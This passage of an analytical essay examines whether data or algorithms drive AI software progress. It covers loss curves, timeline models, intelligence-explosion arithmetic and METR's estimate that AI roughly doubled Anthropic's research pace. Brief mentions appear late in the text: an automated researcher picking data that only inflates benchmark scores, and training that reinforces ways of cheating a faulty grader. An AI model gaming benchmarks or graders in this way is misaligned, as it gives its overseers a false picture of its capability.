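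Anthropic's curve suggests another explanation. According to figures in 机器之心, its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.026 a year from then until Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. The rate increased by at most half, far less than sevenfold. Yet over the whole period the two laboratories' losses fell by similar proportions, 23% for OpenAI from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% for Anthropic from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2.

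Percentages are a crude way to compare losses on different code, because some of each loss is irreducible. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if OpenAI kept building on old pretrained models while it concentrated on reasoning, then released several years of pretraining research at once. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also fit this explanation. Delayed release seems the best single explanation of the sharp bend, but it leaves open whether the research concerned data or algorithms.

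It may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's unreleased models have also improved quickly. Their loss fell from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, an annualized rate nearly three times the company's early pace, though three models in three months are too few to establish a trend.

AI systems that help with research could have sped up both laboratories. Such help would be a cause of better data and algorithms rather than an alternative to them. There is little public evidence on this, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its key evidence redacted at Anthropic's request. Before either company published its loss curves, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration.

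The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a further reason for doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credits AI assistance for the change in 2024, when coding agents were still weak. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later. That would plausibly explain Anthropic's capability scores, but not OpenAI's falling pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss.

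OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but the ECI, which measures capability, showed no comparable change. On 5 December, METR researchers including Megan Kinniment and Manish Shetty suggested that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports.

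Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it reason at length before answering. From 2024 to 2025, models could have gained mainly by making better use of long reasoning, which raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. If those gains then slowed just as pretraining improved, capability would keep rising steadily while the loss began to fall faster. This account fits OpenAI's finding that, as its models' loss has fallen, they have become able to complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

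## What the answer changes in AGI forecasts

Most models of AGI timelines estimate the compute needed to train an AGI with present methods, then project how quickly larger training runs and better software will close the gap. They usually treat software progress as a single rate, so while that rate holds, the forecast is the same whether the gains come from data or algorithms. The source matters if gains from one of them run out, or if AI systems take over the research.

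### Cotra's 2020 model

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020, in a report on "biological anchors" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. She then projected that better algorithms would lower this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise how much compute developers could afford. Her median estimate was that developers would be able to afford the required compute around 2050.

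Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a gain of 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. The best evidence at the time, from image classifiers, suggested halving every 16 months. Anson Ho explains in an essay for Epoch AI that she chose a slower rate partly because progress on benchmarks can overstate overall progress.

A calculation with round numbers, not Cotra's own, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the compute required is 100 billion times what developers can afford, and affordable compute grows 1.8-fold a year. Closing the gap then takes 30 years if software improves 1.3-fold a year, and 15 if it improves threefold. Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's judgement that underestimating software progress may have made Cotra's forecast more than a decade too late. Ho reports that Cotra's estimate has since moved to somewhere in the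 2030s.

Data appears in Cotra's forecast only as part of the compute requirement, since a larger model needs more training examples and each example takes compute to process. She assumed developers would be able to get the examples.

### Two later models

A 2023 model from Epoch AI has a similar structure. Its compute requirement is calculated by extending the Chinchilla scaling law to the point where a judge would struggle to tell an AI's scientific papers from an expert's. Software progress starts at the rate seen in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, adjusted for the different field. Progress then slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which in the median simulation is about 160,000 times the 2023 level.

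Epoch AI's model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. It also gives a 10% chance of a date after 2084, because spending and software can both reach their limits before transformative AI arrives. Epoch AI presented these dates as what the trends imply, not as its overall view.

The 2023 model does not limit the supply of data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would need about 1,800 trillion tokens, six times the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Better software would reduce the requirement, but some of that improvement would have to come from better data.

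The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model calculates software progress instead of extending a trend. In the model, research output depends on compute for experiments, coding labour and "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to try. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding and then more of the choosing, so software improves faster and produces still better systems. Each improvement also takes more research than the last, which slows progress. The group relies mainly on extending the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when coding will be automated.

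The AI Futures Model has no separate input for data either. It implicitly assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms, which could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The group behind the model has since updated its forecasts several times. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he was less confident than the group seemed to be that AI progress would keep accelerating.

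### A worked timeline

How much could a separate rate for data change a forecast? Suppose AGI needs a million times more effective compute than the largest training runs have now. Suppose also that training compute grows 4-fold a year and software efficiency 6-fold, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. The time to AGI is then

ln(1,000,000) / ln(24) = 4.3 years.

These inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows how large the gap is, and published estimates of software progress range from well below to well above 6-fold a year. The example is useful for comparing what happens when one input stops.

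| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 24-fold | 4.3 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 13-fold | 5.4 |
| Data stops improving | 7.3-fold | 7.0 |
| Compute stops growing | 6-fold | 7.7 |
| Compute stops growing, and half of software progress depended on its growth | 2.4-fold | 15.4 |

In the second and third rows, data accounts for two thirds of software progress on a logarithmic scale, the share that Patel and Han measured in small models. Without data progress, software improves only 1.8-fold a year (the cube root of 6). Patel and Han's results allow a share between about half and nine tenths, which would make the third row's forecast 6 to 9 years. Data progress is also unlikely to stop suddenly. If it continued for two more years and then stopped, AGI would arrive after 5.8 years.

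The last row has the largest effect. Chips, electricity or money could become scarce enough to slow the growth of compute. A forecaster who expects this should care more about how much software progress depends on growing compute than about how the rest divides between data and algorithms.

### When AI systems do the research

The worked timeline assumes constant rates. If AI systems could do AI research, each improvement might speed up the next one. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind that sustains itself without more chips. Whether one would happen depends largely on a number called r, which Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use to describe the returns to research:

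r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The efficiency in the formula is usually called "algorithmic," but the estimates used in it include gains from data.

In the simplest version of the model, AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Ideas also become harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1, and each doubling is faster than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

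| r | Second doubling | First ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 4.0 months | 40 months |
| 1.3 | 3.4 months | 22 months |
| 1.6 | 3.1 months | 16 months |

This version ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments, which would not double along with the workforce. More detailed models include it.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many assume software efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, as Ho guesses, r roughly doubles, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, finds an intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all other inputs combined.

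### Does growing compute inflate r?

Researchers estimated r from years in which training compute grew rapidly. In an explosion, compute would be nearly constant, so innovations that depend on scale would bring smaller gains. For example, a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 after a thousandfold increase in training compute might reduce it by only a factor of 1.1 without that increase. A historical estimate of r would therefore be too high for an explosion.

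In September 2026 Forethought suggested that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. In the table above, lowering r from 1.6 to 0.8 increases the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 16 months to more than eight years.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects a much smaller correction. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports that efficiency improved about 3-fold.

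To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. Matching this smaller model with the old methods might take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, it would fall by about a sixth if the first gain is 3, or about a quarter if it is the unrounded 3.3. An r of 1.6 would become 1.3 or 1.2, still enough for an explosion.

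The correction is small because the comparison covers only a year and its baseline already includes the transformer. Studies of published models often use a baseline from before the transformer, so their estimates may need a much larger correction. Davidson's reply is therefore more convincing for a laboratory's own figures than for most public estimates. He is also guessing how laboratories measure their progress, and he urges them to publish the results of both calculations.

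Ho thinks an explosion probably won't happen. It would require AI researchers to find methods that bring large gains at the present scale of training, and he thinks such methods are hard to find because people would otherwise have found more of them already. Still, he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within one year of automated research at roughly 15%. He adds that the compute bottleneck may be weaker for data. If better reinforcement learning environments can produce most of the gains, an explosion might not need larger training runs.

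### Could a lack of data stop the acceleration?

If data has produced most software progress, a shortage of good data might prevent an intelligence explosion, though Forethought expects it would only delay one. Forethought worries least about the amount of data, because better software reduces the data needed for a given ability and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Today's methods, from filtering text to paying experts, mostly collect what skilled people already know. Once AI systems are better than the best people, there will be no better human examples to collect. The systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by using a lot of computation to work through a problem and then training on the result.

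New methods would also make old training data less useful. A language model learns how the transformer works from millions of explanations and programs, but there would be no comparable material on a design that an AI system had just invented. The system could write the missing explanations, but current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well.

Forethought argues that both problems would lengthen every doubling by about the same proportion. If each doubling takes 50% longer, then with an r of 1.6 the first two take 6 and 4.6 months instead of 4 and 3.1, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

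The weak point is r, which researchers estimated from years when developers could draw on a large store of human knowledge. Suppose two thirds of software progress came from data, and half of that came from using up this store. Without those gains, an r of 1.6 would fall to about 1.1, close to the point where acceleration stops. Forethought accepts that existing forecasts are too aggressive if improving data becomes much harder, but argues that data in many fields has been approaching the level of top experts for some time, possibly without any slowdown.

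A lack of data could also delay the start of an intelligence explosion. There is plenty of code to learn from, but hardly any record of how good researchers decide which experiment to run. If training on one research skill does little to improve others, developers may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay automated AI research.

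Forethought expects that after an intelligence explosion, AI systems will learn from experience at least as efficiently as people do, so they could learn ordinary jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. The recordings would help AI meet that schedule only if the more efficient learning algorithm already existed, so this part of the forecast depends on algorithms even if data drove most earlier progress.

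### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

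Other ways of analysing the same scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without people involved.

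Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors, so the public has to take much of this on trust. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether better data or better algorithms produced the acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

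Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private, where it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and considered a figure above 2x plausible.

One alternative explanation is a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, with the same trend before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have improved because it was unusually large, and quotes Anthropic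 crediting the jump to human research. Both points are compatible with METR's 80%, which refers to the pace in October, but they suggest that AI contributed less over the whole year.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automating research tasks will greatly speed up research. He was responding in September to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking the share of the company's research done by AI. Claude "led" 26% of that research at the time, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

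Narayanan compares this with software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which release products only moderately faster and still need people for the work that nobody can specify precisely. METR's later finding partly addresses his doubts, because AECI measures the models that the research produces rather than the number of tasks AI performed. However, AECI mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks, and Narayanan's doubts are strongest about tasks that are not well specified.

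### What a doubling would imply

If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its usual rate, software progress must more than double. In the worked timeline, effective compute would have to grow 576-fold a year (24 squared) instead of 24-fold. Compute would still contribute a factor of 4, so software would have to contribute a factor of 144 instead of 6, which is 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. With overall progress doubled, AGI would take 2.2 years instead of 4.3.

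Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic employees informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. This agreement is only weak support for her estimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and her result depends heavily on the weight she gives to labour.

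The implications of METR's finding for r are less clear. Davidson treats it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. A doubling without faster growth in compute counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not rule out a limit at several times the present pace. It also does not show what would happen if training compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute grew throughout.

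Davidson notes that if AI didn't cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor growth in compute for experiments sped up, then the same amount of research must have started to produce more progress, which would itself raise r. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson expected automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

### Which work is easiest to automate?

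Some parts of AI research are probably much easier to automate than others, and filtering and testing data looks easiest. Language models already rate web pages for educational value, and a small training run can show within hours whether a new filter helps. In DataComp-LM, datasets ranked almost the same at two model sizes, so many small experiments can replace a few large ones. An automated researcher could test thousands of mixtures this way. But it could choose data that only raises benchmark scores, or a filter too strict for the largest models, so someone would still need to check the best candidates in larger runs.

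**Building reinforcement learning environments** is harder but promising. Forethought expects AI systems to write tests, grading rules and environments, and argues that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. The approach works well for programming, where an AI system can run the code, but less well for research judgement, where it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. A faulty grading program can also do harm, because training will reinforce whatever the program rewards, including ways of cheating it.

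**New architectures** are easier to propose than to test. An AI system can write a new kind of attention in minutes and try it on a model as small as the one in the nanoGPT speedrun, but the most valuable changes may show their benefits only in large runs. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. More AI researchers would produce more candidates but would not add compute to test them.

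AI assistance may speed up data progress first. That would shorten the time until AI can do most AI research, particularly if data has been the main source of software gains. It would do less to sustain an intelligence explosion, because the easiest data work to automate is sorting and rewriting what people already know. After that, continued acceleration would depend more on whether AI systems can create training data better than any human expert's, or find learning algorithms whose advantages show up in small experiments.
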